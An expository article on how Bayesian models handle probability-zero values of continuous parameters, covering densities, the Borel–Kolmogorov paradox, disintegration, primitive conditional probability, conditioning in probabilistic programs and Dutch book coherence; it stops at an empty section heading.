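# Probability-zero priors for continuous parameters and how Bayesian models treat impossible values

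## Priors, densities and the different kinds of zero probability

Bayesian statistics represents uncertainty about an unknown quantity by a probability distribution and revises it as data come in. Often the quantity is continuous, such as a bent coin's chance of landing heads, which might be any number from 0 to 1. A distribution that spreads smoothly over these values gives probability zero to each individual value, including the true one. Statisticians also give probability zero to whole ranges of values. For example, someone who is sure that a coin can't be bent very far may use a distribution that runs only from 0.4 to 0.6, which gives probability zero to everything outside that range. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether a rational person may ever give probability zero to something that could be true, and statisticians have to decide where to allow it in each model.

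### A coin of unknown bias

θ (theta) is the coin's chance of heads, a physical fact about the coin. Bayesians describe a person's beliefs about θ with credences, which are degrees of belief represented by numbers from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept. First, credences should obey the axioms of probability. They are never negative, the credence in all the possibilities together is 1, and the credence that one or the other of two mutually exclusive possibilities is true is the sum of their separate credences. Second, when evidence arrives, a person should reduce to zero the credence of every possibility it rules out, then scale up the rest by a common factor until the total is 1 again. The prior is the distribution over θ before taking the data into account, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards.

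A prior over a short list of candidate values simply assigns a probability to each. The textbook *Statistical Inference for Everyone*, in *Moving Toward the Continuous*, starts with eleven candidate coins; a person with no reason to prefer any of them would give each a credence of 1/11. But a real bent coin may have a value between the candidates, such as 0.132464. If the list is extended to a thousand or a million coins, each candidate's probability shrinks towards zero, and in practice nobody can tell 0.132464 from 0.132465 by tossing. The book therefore replaces the list with a density, which is a curve over the whole range from 0 to 1. The area under the curve over an interval is the probability of that interval, and the total area is 1.

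The simplest and oldest density is a flat line at height 1, which makes the probability of any interval equal to its length, so θ has probability 0.1 of lying between 0.3 and 0.4. Bayes used it in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, which the Royal Society heard in December 1763, after his death. He imagined a level square table and a ball that is equally likely to come to rest on any equal part of it. A line through the resting place fixes the unknown chance that a later ball lands on a given side, so each later ball acts as a coin toss. Bayes proved that the line falls between two given points with a probability equal to the distance between them divided by the width of the table. He wanted the chance that the unknown probability lies "somewhere between any two degrees of probability that can be named", not the chance of one exact degree.

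Bayes was less sure that the flat prior suits an event about which one knows nothing. According to the covering letter by his friend Richard Price, Bayes first took the even spread as a postulate, then worried that not everyone would find it reasonable, and argued for it another way. A person who knows nothing about an event has no reason to expect one number of successes in a run of trials rather than another, and the table makes every number equally likely. In ten throws, each of the eleven possible totals, from zero to ten, has probability 1/11.

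That figure is useful for working out a posterior. Suppose the coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. The likelihood is the probability of these data regarded as a function of θ, here 120θ⁷(1 − θ)³, where 120 counts the orders in which seven heads and three tails can fall. It comes to about 0.27 at θ = 0.7 and 0.12 at θ = 0.5. It is not a distribution over θ, since the area under it is 1/11. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density by the likelihood and divides by the overall probability of the data:

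posterior density = 1 × 120θ⁷(1 − θ)³ ÷ (1/11) = 1320θ⁷(1 − θ)³

Statisticians often use beta distributions to describe unknown proportions. The distribution Beta(α, β), with α and β both positive, has a density proportional to θᵅ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵝ⁻¹ between 0 and 1. When α and β are both 1, both exponents are zero, so Beta(1,1) is the flat prior. The likelihood of y heads in n tosses is proportional to θʸ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʸ. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(α + y, β + n − y). For example, with a Beta(1,1) prior, seven heads in ten tosses give a Beta(8,4) posterior.

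The same rule works for a prior that is far from flat. The online textbook *Bayes Rules!*, in *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, applies it to a fictional candidate whose support in 30 earlier polls hovered around 45%. The prior based on those polls is Beta(45,55). A new poll finds 30 supporters among 50 voters, which makes the posterior Beta(75,75). The mean of a beta distribution is α/(α + β), so it moves from 0.45 to 0.50, while the proportion of supporters in the new poll is 0.60. The coin's flat prior carries much less weight, so the posterior mean of 8/12, or about 0.67, is close to 0.7, the proportion of heads in the data, which is also where the curve peaks.

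### Heights and areas

The density at that peak is 1320 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 2.9. Probabilities are areas under the curve, so its height can exceed 1 even though no probability can. Between 0.69 and 0.71 the curve is nearly level, and the area is close to 2.9 × 0.02, or more exactly 0.059. After ten tosses, a person who began with the flat prior has a credence of about 6% that θ is within 0.01 of 0.7, up from 2% before. The exact value 0.7 is an interval of zero width, so its area and probability are zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same calculation for the hypothesis that the coin is perfectly fair, which has probability 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 under the flat prior.

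The posterior density of 2.9 at θ = 0.7 measures probability per unit of θ. Dividing the posterior probability of an interval centred on 0.7 by the interval's width gives 2.71 for the interval from 0.6 to 0.8 and 2.93 for the interval from 0.69 to 0.71. The ratio approaches 2.935 as the interval narrows. The density also depends on the units. If the coin's bias is measured in percentage points, the same credences give a density of 0.029 at 70. Changing the units does not change the ratio between two densities. The curve is about 2.3 times as high at 0.7 as at 0.5, so a very narrow interval around 0.7 is about 2.3 times as probable as one of equal width around 0.5.

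Even people who know calculus commonly confuse densities with probabilities. In *Confusion about continuous probability densities*, the statistician Andrew Gelman printed his correspondence with a reader who thought a solution in his textbook was wrong. The solution used the height of a normal curve at a single point, and the reader objected that the probability of hitting that point exactly is zero. The reader also admitted to faking an answer on a final exam by giving the density when asked for the probability that a person's height was exactly some value. Gelman replied that he used lower-case p for a density and Pr for a probability, and that a density at 1 is a statement about the limit of probabilities of smaller and smaller intervals around 1. A commenter compared density to speed: a car travelling at 50 miles per hour covers no distance in an instant, and nobody mistakes its speed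 for a distance.

### Why nearly every value gets zero

No prior, flat or otherwise, can give every value of a continuous parameter θ positive probability, as long as probabilities are real numbers. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek, 2003) gives a short proof.

Different exact values of θ exclude one another, so their probabilities add, and the total cannot exceed 1. At most two values can have probability 1/2 or more, because three would total at least 1.5. In general, at most n values can have probability 1/n or more. Every positive number is at least 1/n for some whole number n, so one can list all the values with positive probability by starting with those that have probability 1, then adding those with at least 1/2, then those with at least 1/3, and so on. Each step adds only finitely many values, so the values with positive probability are countable, which means that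 they fit into a single list, possibly an endless one. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can contain all the numbers between 0 and 1, so some of them must be missing from this list, and all the missing values have probability zero.

Under the theorem, a prior can still put positive probability on one exact value, or even on infinitely many if the probabilities shrink fast enough, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. But there can be only countably many such values, so uncountably many values in a continuum still have probability zero.

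O'Neill (2014) proves the same result in *An Exposition of Possibility and Probability*. He sorts the values into bands by probability (between 1/2 and 1, between 1/3 and 1/2, and so on) and shows that infinitely many values in any one band would have an infinite total probability. His proof relies on countable additivity, the axiom that the probabilities of an endless sequence of mutually exclusive propositions add up to the probability that one of them is true. Bruno de Finetti objected to this axiom with a fair lottery that has a ticket for every whole number. Each ticket must have probability zero, since any positive probability, added often enough, would exceed 1. But some ticket is certain to win, and a sum of zeros is zero, so de Finetti concluded that the axiom fails. Its defenders, among them Jon Williamson and Kenny Easwaran, argue that the lottery only looks like a counterexample.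 Rejecting the axiom still would not allow every value of θ to have positive probability, because Hájek's proof needs only finite sums.

Statisticians mostly keep countable additivity. For the coin, this means that all the fractions between 0 and 1 have a total probability of zero under the flat prior, because they can be put in a list and each has probability zero. They include 1/2, 7/10 and every other decimal that anyone could write out in full. The whole interval still has probability 1, even though every point in it has probability zero. Countable additivity applies only to collections that can be listed, and the points in the interval can't be, so no axiom of probability requires anyone to add up their zeros. The probability of an interval comes from the area under the density.

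### Four zeros that are easy to confuse

Statisticians call an event with probability zero a null event, whether or not it is possible. Sorting null events requires the prior's support, which is the set of parameter values for which every interval around the value, however narrow, has positive probability. The support of the flat prior is the whole range from 0 to 1. If a prior has a density of 5 between 0.4 and 0.6 and 0 elsewhere, its support is only the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, including the endpoints.

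| What has probability zero | Example | Density there | Probability of the values within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single point inside the support | θ = 0.7, under the flat prior | 1 | 0.02 |
| A region outside the support | θ from 0.65 to 0.75, under the prior that is flat from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| A point where the density touches zero | θ = 0, under Beta(2,2) | 0 | 0.0003 |
| A contradiction | θ is below 0.3 and also above 0.6 | none | none |

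Under the flat prior, 0.7 has probability zero, as does every other value, because it is a single point. The region from 0.65 to 0.75 has probability zero only because somebody chose a prior that stops at 0.6. A prior that stopped at 0.8 would have given the region a positive probability.

Beta(2,2) has θ = 0, a coin with two tails, in its support, even though its density, 6θ(1 − θ), falls to zero at both ends. This is because any interval that starts at 0 has some area above it. The point θ = 0 is no less probable than θ = 0.7, since a single point has no area whatever the height of the curve. Even if the curve were redrawn to jump to 5 only at θ = 0, the probability of every interval would stay the same. The probability of an interval near 0 depends on the height of the curve across that interval. Beta(2,2) gives the values from 0 to 0.01 a probability of 0.0003, while the flat prior gives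 them 0.01, so nearly two-tailed coins are improbable under Beta(2,2) but not excluded.

The probability axioms require every prior to assign zero to a contradiction. A contradiction and a certain proposition are mutually exclusive, so the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. But "one or the other" is equivalent to the certain proposition alone, which has probability 1, so the contradiction must have probability 0. The hypothesis that θ is 1.3 is also a contradiction, because θ is by definition a chance and no chance is greater than 1.

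The probability alone is not enough to tell which of these cases applies. Pruss (2011) describes two random quantities with identical probabilities, one of which can equal exactly 1/2 while the other cannot. Suppose two machines bend coins at random, and for both, the probability that a coin's bias falls in a given interval equals the interval's length, but the second machine never produces a perfectly fair coin. Every probability is the same for both machines. The support is also the same, because the second machine can still produce coins as close to fair as one likes. O'Neill explains that removing a null event from the set of possibilities leaves all other probabilities unchanged, so probability theory does not determine whether the event was possible. In his account, that depends on what a person knows, and an outcome is possible for someone who does not know it to be false.

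A point inside the support and a region outside it therefore raise different questions. For the point, we can ask whether a person can coherently give probability zero to a value that might be the true one, and how evidence can favour a value whose probability is zero both before and after the evidence is observed. For the region, we can ask whether any coin really has a bias in that range, and how the posterior behaves if the coin being tested does.

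## How updating works when every value has probability zero

Under a flat prior, every exact value of a coin's bias has probability zero both before the first toss and after the last one. People can still learn about the bias because intervals of values have positive probabilities, which evidence can change. The rule used to get 1320θ⁷(1 − θ)³, multiplying the flat density by the likelihood, comes from applying ordinary conditional probability to narrower and narrower intervals.

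### From intervals to densities

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) ÷ P(B)

This ratio formula works whenever P(B) is greater than zero. Let B be seven heads in ten tosses, and let A be the hypothesis that θ is between 0.69 and 0.71, which has a prior probability of 0.02. The likelihood averages 0.267 over this interval, so P(A and B) is 0.02 × 0.267, or about 0.0053. Dividing by P(B), which is 1/11, gives a posterior probability of about 0.059, the same as the area under the posterior curve between 0.69 and 0.71.

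The same steps work for an interval of any width w centred on any value t. To find the probability of A and B together, multiply the prior density by the likelihood at each value and take the area under the resulting curve over the interval. If the prior density and the likelihood are continuous, neither changes much across a narrow interval, so the area is close to w × (prior density at t) × (likelihood at t). Dividing by P(data) gives the posterior probability of the interval. Dividing again by w gives the posterior probability per unit of θ, and w cancels. The approximation becomes exact as the interval shrinks:

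posterior density at t = prior density at t × likelihood at t ÷ P(data)

Bayes' rule for densities divides by P(data), which is positive, and not by the probability that θ is exactly t, which is zero. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, derives the rule without assuming continuity. Over every set of values that has a probability, the area under the posterior density must equal the set's posterior probability. This determines the density's height everywhere except possibly on a null set.

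P(data) is the average of the likelihood over the prior. The density at 0.7 rises to 2.9 because coins with a bias near 0.7 produce seven heads in ten about 2.9 times as often as a coin drawn at random from the prior. If the proportion of heads stays at 0.7 as the tosses continue, the figures are:

| Data | Probability that θ is between 0.69 and 0.71 | Density at 0.7 | Probability that θ is exactly 0.7 |
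|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.059 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.51 | 27.5 | 0 |
| 70,000 heads in 100,000 | nearly 1 | 275 | 0 |

After 100,000 tosses, the probability that θ lies outside the interval is less than one in a hundred billion. The interval from 0.699 to 0.701, which is a tenth as wide, has a probability of 0.51. Enough tosses with this proportion of heads will bring the probability of any interval around 0.7, however narrow, arbitrarily close to 1. The probability that θ is exactly 0.7 stays at zero. Some philosophers count this against zero priors, but a person betting on the next toss needs only areas under the curve.

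Evidence can also favour one exact value over another when both have probability zero. After seven heads in ten tosses, a very narrow interval around 0.7 is 2.3 times as probable as one of equal width around 0.5, and after 700 heads in 1,000 it is more than 10³⁵ times as probable.

### When the observation is a null event

The number of heads in ten tosses is a whole number, so every possible result has positive probability. But if a model treats a length, weight or waiting time as continuous, every exact value has probability zero, and conditioning on the observed value with the ratio formula gives zero divided by zero.

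Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, work through an example that could describe waiting for a bus. Here θ is the unknown rate at which buses arrive, per minute. Its prior density is 4θe⁻²ᶿ, which has a mean of 1, and the density of a wait of y minutes, given θ, is θe⁻ʸᶿ. The textbook method replaces the probabilities in Bayes' theorem with densities. For a wait of exactly 4 minutes, this gives a posterior density of 108θ²e⁻⁶ᶿ, with a mean of 0.5.

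The ratio formula gives nearly the same answer if the passenger's watch has limited precision. Suppose the watch shows only whole minutes, so that "4 minutes" means somewhere between 3.5 and 4.5. The model gives that range a probability of about 0.038, so the formula doesn't divide by zero, and the posterior mean is 0.505. With a watch accurate to the nearest second, the mean agrees with 0.5 to five decimal places. Yan and colleagues show that if the densities are continuous, conditioning on a small interval around y gives a result that approaches that of the density formula as the interval shrinks.

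Every real measurement is rounded in this way. As Myrvold points out, even an observer with infinite powers of discrimination could record only finitely many different results in a finite notebook with a finite alphabet. The density formula is a convenient approximation to conditioning on the rounded value, and a very good one when the rounding is fine compared with the features of the model. (An observation that the model rules out altogether, such as a negative waiting time, is a separate problem, because narrow intervals around it have probability zero too.)

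The choice of units doesn't affect the posterior either. Recording the wait in seconds, or recording its logarithm, multiplies the density of the observation by a factor that depends only on the observed value. That factor is the same for every θ, so it cancels when the posterior is scaled to have a total area of 1.

### Two coins with the same bias

Problems arise when someone conditions on an event of probability zero without saying what was measured. Suppose two people independently bend coins, and the biases θ₁ and θ₂ have flat priors. A reliable informant says the biases are exactly equal. What should we believe about θ₁?

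The possible pairs are the points in a square, with θ₁ on the horizontal axis and θ₂ on the vertical axis. The probability of any region is its area. The pairs with equal biases form the diagonal, which has no area, so the informant's statement had probability zero.

One approach is to read the statement as "the difference between the biases is 0" and approximate it by a difference smaller than some small number ε. The qualifying pairs form a strip along the diagonal. At each value of θ₁, the strip extends ε above and below the diagonal, except for slight clipping at the corners. Every value of θ₁ therefore gets an equal share of the area, and the conditional density of θ₁ becomes flat as ε shrinks.

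We could also read the condition θ₁ = θ₂ as "the ratio of the biases is 1", and approximate it by requiring θ₂/θ₁ to be within ε of 1. Then θ₂ has to be within εθ₁ of θ₁. The pairs that qualify form a wedge that starts at the corner where both biases are 0 and widens steadily along the diagonal. The wedge's height at θ₁ = x is proportional to x, so the density must be 2x for the total probability to be 1.

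The probability that θ₁ is below 0.5 is 0.5 under the flat density but 0.25 under 2x. If we use the ratio of the chances of tails instead, the density is 2(1 − x) and the probability is 0.75. Yet "difference 0" and "ratio 1" describe the same pairs of coins, except that the ratio is undefined when both biases are 0.

This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, and it looks less strange before the limits are taken. A difference of less than 0.01 and a ratio between 0.99 and 1.01 are both events with positive probability. The probability that θ₁ is below 0.5 is 0.5 given the first event and about 0.251 given the second. These probabilities need not agree, because the two events are different pieces of evidence. For example, biases of 0.100 and 0.105 satisfy the condition on the difference but not the one on the ratio. As ε gets smaller, both regions shrink to the same diagonal, but their shapes remain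 different for every positive ε.

The bus passenger could change units without changing the posterior because the conversion factor depended only on the observation, so it cancelled. Switching from the difference to the ratio multiplies the joint density along the diagonal by θ₁. This factor doesn't cancel because θ₁ is the unknown quantity.

Bungert and Wacker (2020), in *The lion in the attic*, show how sharp the conflict can be with two independent standard normal variables, X and Y. The conditions X + Y = 0 and Y/X = −1 hold for the same pairs of values, except where X is 0, but they lead to different densities for X. Learning that X + Y = 0 gives a density proportional to exp(−x²), which peaks at x = 0. Learning that Y/X = −1 gives one proportional to |x|exp(−x²), which is 0 at x = 0. The paper adds that countless other answers are possible, and that conditioning on (X + Y)exp((X − Y)²)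 = 0 gives one of them.

In the original version of the paradox, someone picks a point at random on the surface of a spherical Earth, and we learn that it lies on the great circle through Greenwich and the poles. Myrvold asks for the probability that the point is closer to the equator than to a pole. Half of the circle's length is closer to the equator, which suggests 1/2. But a narrow band between two neighbouring meridians is widest at the equator and vanishes at the poles, so about 0.707 of its area is closer to the equator. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) traces the puzzle to Joseph Bertrand. Émile Borel discussed it in 1909, and Andrei Kolmogorov discussed it in 1933 in the book that gave probability theory its standard axioms.

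### Limits of neighbourhoods

One response is to require anyone who asks for a probability given a null event (one with probability zero) to also name a sequence of events with positive probability, known as neighbourhoods, that shrink down to it. Borel wanted theoretical divisions into null events to be approximated by divisions into events of positive probability, and *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* suggests that something like this is needed to rule out nonsense. The physicist E. T. Jaynes went further and called the term "great circle" ambiguous until someone specifies the limiting operation that produces it. Myrvold thinks this is confused, because a circle is the same set of points whichever regions shrink to it, and only the conditional probabilities depend on the regions.

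Even with the sequence fixed, the limit can never supply a probability for every event, as Saad (2026) proves in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*. In the two-coin example, the limit is taken over narrower and narrower strips around the diagonal. Any fixed strip has a limiting probability of 1, because the later strips all lie inside it. The diagonal has a limiting probability of 0, because it has no area and every strip has some. Someone who used the limit for every event would therefore respond to learning that the biases are equal by becoming certain that they are not. These limiting probabilities also violate countable additivity, which requires the diagonal to have probability 1 if every strip in a sequence shrinking to it has probability 1.

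The remedy is to use the limits only for well-behaved events, such as θ₁ falling in a given interval, and to build a distribution on the diagonal from those limits. Saad cites a 1979 theorem by Johann Pfanzagl showing that this gives a proper conditional distribution, for almost every observed value, as long as the neighbourhoods all come from one fixed measured variable. The strips and the wedges both meet this condition, since the strips come from the difference and the wedges from the ratio, but the theorem doesn't determine which variable to use.

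Bungert and Wacker try to settle that geometrically. They spread the probability over the null set according to the original density and the set's own length or area, which amounts to using neighbourhoods of constant width. For the two coins, this means using the strip, which gives the flat density. But the width of a neighbourhood depends on the coordinates. If we describe each coin by the logarithm of its bias, a constant width corresponds to a constant ratio, and the same procedure gives the density 2x. Bungert and Wacker make an exception for anyone interested in a particular variable.

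Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, instead treat the measure of distance as a part of the model that the statistician has to state along with the prior. They tested this by simulating measurements of an object's orientation in space. One instrument gave a noisy reading of the whole orientation, and another fixed one of the angles almost exactly. The second instrument's error was an angle in space in one version and a difference between dial readings in the other. Two analysts had the same prior and data but assumed different distances. Over 2,000 trials at each noise level, 90% intervals had the right coverage when the assumed distance matched the instrument. The other analyst's intervals could be badly off, although the two nearly agreed when the noise was small. Neither distance was right in both versions. The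 result supports the ordinary reading of the paradox, that the missing information is how someone found out that the null event occurred.

### Conditioning on a variable

Kolmogorov concluded that conditioning on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero is inadmissible. In the sphere example, he allowed a distribution of latitude on a great circle only when the circle is treated as one of a family that divides up the whole sphere. The modern version of this idea is called disintegration.

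1. Choose a variable Z that somebody could observe. Its possible values divide the space of possibilities into slices, one for each value.
2. Give each slice its own probability distribution, confined to that slice.
3. Check that the average of these distributions, weighted by the probability distribution of Z, gives back the original probability of every event A:

P(A) = ∫ P(A | Z = z) p(z) dz

For the two coins, the difference divides the square into parallel diagonal lines, and the ratio divides it into rays from one corner. The main diagonal belongs to both families. Let A be the event that θ₁ is below 0.5, which has a prior probability of 0.5, and let Z be the ratio θ₂/θ₁. Half of all pairs have Z at most 1, and for each such value the conditional probability of A is 0.25. A quarter of the pairs have Z between 1 and 2. Over this range, the conditional probability rises from 0.25 to 1,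 because θ₂ cannot exceed 1 and a larger Z therefore requires a smaller θ₁. Its average is 0.5. The remaining quarter have Z above 2, which makes A certain. The weighted average is 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.5, which matches the prior probability of A. So 2x is the right density for someone who observes the ratio and gets 1. The flat density passes the same check for someone who observes the difference and gets 0.

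The check doesn't fix the distribution on any single slice. We could put any distribution on the ray where the ratio is exactly 1 without changing the average, because that ray has probability zero. Yan and colleagues illustrate this by replacing the posterior for a wait of exactly 42 with an unrelated one. The two versions agree on every event of positive probability, and the probability that an actual wait will be exactly 42 is zero. Statisticians normally avoid the issue by requiring the conditional distributions to change continuously from slice to slice, which rules out exceptions like this one.

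Disintegration therefore gives a rule for updating on whatever value Z turns out to have, and its guarantee applies to the rule as a whole. This is enough for most Bayesian statistics, because the data are the value of a variable that the statistician chose before seeing the result, and the posterior is the rule applied to that value. But we can't use the rule to answer the question about the informant unless we also know what the informant was observing. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, whom Myrvold quotes, accepts the consequence that a conditional probability generally depends on the event, the condition, and the set of alternatives to the condition.

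Kolmogorov's general definition also allows conditioning on any suitable collection of yes-or-no questions, even if the questions don't amount to observing a single variable, and this can give odd results. Suppose someone learns, for every list of numbers, whether θ is on it. The answers reveal θ exactly, since one of the lists contains only the true value. But the prior probability of each list is zero, so the definition counts the answers as uninformative, and the credence that θ is below 0.5 doesn't change. Easwaran's proposal removes this problem by allowing only collections that come from dividing the possibilities into cells and asking about every measurable combination of cells.

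In 2024, Klaus Mosegaard and Andrew Curtis argued that conditional densities are inadmissible and that Bayes' theorem therefore fails for continuous quantities. In one of their examples, which has two unknown velocities, they condition on the data and then on the velocities being equal, and the result depends on how they parametrise the problem. Yan and colleagues answer that conditioning on the data is sound but conditioning on the equality is not, because the equality is a bare null event. Mosegaard and Curtis have since published a response. The advice from Yan and colleagues also applies to the coins. If we are sure that the biases are equal, we should use a model with one bias and choose a prior for it directly. If we think they are merely similar, we can use a joint prior in which they are correlated. Both options require information about our prior beliefs that two separate flat priors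 don't contain.

### Conditional probability as a starting point

Other authors still condition on the null event alone but stop using the ratio formula to define conditional probability. Karl Popper, Alfréd Rényi and Alan Hájek, among others, have recommended taking conditional probability as primitive. P(A | B) is then a basic quantity with its own axioms, and the unconditional probability of A is its probability given something certain. *The axiomatic melting pot* describes Pankraz's older, related system from 1930s Prague, in which the probability of one event given another is well defined even if the condition has probability zero, as long as the condition is not impossible.

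Myrvold sets out a version of Rényi's axioms. For each permitted condition B, the probabilities given B obey the usual rules, and B itself has probability 1. The different conditions are linked by a multiplication rule:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C)

If P(B | C) is positive, we can divide by it and recover the ratio formula. If it is zero, both sides of the rule are zero whatever the value of P(A | B and C), so the rule does not determine that value.

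Defining these probabilities is attractive because some of them seem obvious. If a coin's bias is exactly 0.7, the probability of heads is 0.7, and it would be strange to call this undefined merely because the prior is continuous. In an example that Myrvold adapts from Hájek, someone picks a number between 0 and 1 from a flat distribution, and we learn that it is either 1/4 or 3/4. Most people would say the probability that it is 1/4 is 1/2.

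Myrvold doubts that the second answer is as secure as it looks. Suppose that the distribution has density 2x instead. An interval around 3/4 is then three times as probable as an equally narrow one around 1/4, so many people would call 3/4 more probable. But if X has a flat distribution, its square root has density 2x. Learning that X is 1/4 or 3/4 is the same as learning that √X is 1/2 or about 0.866. Comparing narrow intervals around the two values of √X gives the smaller value a probability of about 0.37, while comparing them around the two values of X gives 1/2. To keep the answer of 1/2 and avoid the contradiction, we would have to treat the members of any finite set as equally probable under every continuous distribution, even one with a sharp peak at one member and almost nothing near the others.

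Appeals to symmetry can also conflict with countable additivity. Suppose we learn that θ is a fraction. It is natural to require that intervals of equal length still have equal probability, as they do under the flat prior. Each fraction must then have conditional probability zero, although θ is certain to be one of them. The probabilities of the fractions therefore sum to zero instead of one, as in de Finetti's lottery.

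In another example, due to Cian Dorr, two symmetries conflict. The Eternal Coin is a fair coin tossed every day through an infinite past and future. Let P be the proposition that it landed heads on every past day and F that it will land heads on every future day. Both have probability zero. Since the tosses are independent, the probability of heads today should be 1/2 given P and 1/2 given F. But no day is special, so the probabilities shouldn't change if we move the calendar forward a day. That move turns P into "heads today and P", and "heads today and F" into F. The odds of P against "heads today and F" must therefore equal the odds of "heads today and P" against F. Adding "heads today" to a proposition can't make it more probable, so the first odds are at least as high as those of P against F, and the second are at most as high. If P and F each have a positive probability given that at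 least one of them is true, the odds can be equal only if heads today is certain given P and certain given F. Dorr accepts this and gives up independence. Myrvold would rather leave the probabilities undefined.

Myrvold allows some exceptions, including the likelihood. Because θ is the quantity under study, the model itself specifies one way of dividing the possibilities, so we can safely call 0.7 the probability of heads given that θ is exactly 0.7. But the calculations never require conditioning on an exact value. The probability that θ is in some interval and the coin lands heads is the area over that interval under the curve of θ times the prior density, and a statistician can work with such areas throughout.

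This seems right for statistics. For the two coins, the flat density and 2x can both satisfy Rényi's multiplication rule, so taking conditional probability as primitive allows an answer but doesn't determine it. Myrvold asks those who use such probabilities to specify their values. In a later book, Rényi revised his main definition to exclude conditions with probability zero.

### Conditioning in probabilistic programs

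In a probabilistic programming language, the user writes a program that draws random quantities and states which observations were made, and the system computes the posterior. The system has to return an answer even when the observations have probability zero, so the language needs a fixed rule for that case. Saad analyses how such languages handle it. Major languages, including Stan, Pyro, PyMC and Gen, weight each run of the program by the density of the observations. For ordinary statistical models, this is the density form of Bayes' rule. Saad shows that it can fail when the observation is a function of quantities that the program has already drawn.

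Let X follow the standard normal distribution, and suppose we observe that X² = 4. X must be 2 or −2, and by symmetry each has probability 1/2. A common rule of thumb uses probabilities for discrete quantities and densities for continuous ones. The density of X at 2 is about 0.054, the probability that X² = 4 given X = 2 is 1, and the density of X² at 4 is about 0.027. The rule therefore gives X = 2 a "probability" of 0.054 × 1 ÷ 0.027 = 2 instead of 1/2. It gives the same result for X = −2, so the total is 4.

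The error came from dividing one density by the other as if the interval widths cancelled. If X² is within ε of 4, then X is within about ε/4 of 2 or −2, because X² changes four times as fast as X at those points. The interval for X is therefore a quarter as wide, and dividing each result by 4 gives the correct value, 1/2. Saad's general version of Bayes' rule includes this correction for the rate at which the observed quantity changes as the hidden ones change.

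Real systems don't usually print a probability of 2. Some draw values of X from the prior and give each a weight of zero, because none has a square of exactly 4. Others make the user add artificial noise, for example by treating X² as measured with a small random error, which changes the model and its inferences.

Another of Saad's examples mixes continuous and discrete observations. A program tosses a fair coin. After heads, it draws a number from the flat distribution between 0 and 1, and after tails it picks 0 or 1 with equal probability. The observed number is exactly 1. This observation has probability 1/4, all of it from tails, so the ratio formula applies and tails is certain. A system gives tails a probability of only 1/3 if it treats the density after heads, which is 1 per unit of length, as a probability and compares it with the probability of 1/2 after tails.

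A harder case comes from earlier work by Jules Jacobs, in which a program tosses a coin to decide whether to take a noisy measurement of a person's height or weight. The user enters 2 metres for the height and 90 kilograms for the weight. Under the usual density rule, switching from metres to centimetres changes the posterior probability that the program measured the height. To fix this, Jacobs let users attach a small interval to each observation and took the limit as the intervals shrink. This removes the dependence on units, but the answer then depends on the relative widths that the user chose for the height and weight intervals. The program's condition is that either the height was measured and came to 2, or the weight was measured and came to 90. Saad objects that this is not an observation of any single variable, because no one variable can produce the whole family of such conditions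 as the two numbers vary.

Saad's proposed language therefore requires each program to end by returning the quantity that the user observes, followed by one statement of its value. Every path through the program then contributes to the distribution of the same observable, and disintegration determines the posterior for almost every value. Saad provides the mathematics but leaves the implementation to others. He knows of no existing language that supports the approach in full generality, and expects that generating samples that satisfy an exact condition, such as X² = 4, will be one of the main difficulties.

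## Whether it is coherent to give a possible value probability zero

The flat prior gives probability zero to the hypothesis that θ is exactly 0.5, even though a coin can be perfectly fair. This passes the usual test of rational credences, called coherence. But since 1955 some philosophers have defended a stricter test, which every continuous prior fails, including the flat one.

### Coherence

De Finetti identified a person's credence in a proposition with the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet on it. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain would buy or sell for 30 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that he called credences incoherent if some set of bets at these prices is sure to lose money. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. A person with a credence of 0.6 in heads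 and 0.6 in tails would pay $1.20 for a $1 ticket on each. Only one ticket can pay out, so the person loses 20 cents either way.

Anyone whose credences break the axioms of probability is open to a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: if the credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at the corresponding prices guarantees a loss. The flat prior obeys the axioms, so it is coherent. At a fair price, the average gain from a bet over all values of θ, weighted by the prior, is zero, and so is the average gain from any finite set of such bets. A set that lost money for every value of θ would have a negative average, so no such set exists.

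Giving each value of θ probability zero doesn't make the flat prior incoherent. Someone with this prior might give away tickets that pay $1 if θ is exactly 0.5, exactly 0.7, and so on through any finite list of values. They would lose a dollar if θ were on the list and nothing if it were not, so the loss isn't certain. Giving away a ticket on every value from 0 to 1 would guarantee a loss, but the definition of coherence allows only finitely many bets.

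Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, gives a reason not to worry about the uncountable set of tickets. If people trade only at prices slightly better than fair, the seller must charge a positive amount for every ticket. Uncountably many positive amounts add up to infinity, so the seller can't lose. With a countably infinite set of tickets, the extra charges can shrink fast enough to have a small total, so the seller can still lose. People who accept bets of this kind therefore have a reason to require countable additivity without requiring the probabilities of uncountably many values to add up.

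The loss in a Dutch book is hypothetical, since anyone can refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the Dutch book argument exposes a defect in how a person evaluates options, but only if we assume that the person's credences determine which bets they regard as fair.

### The free ticket

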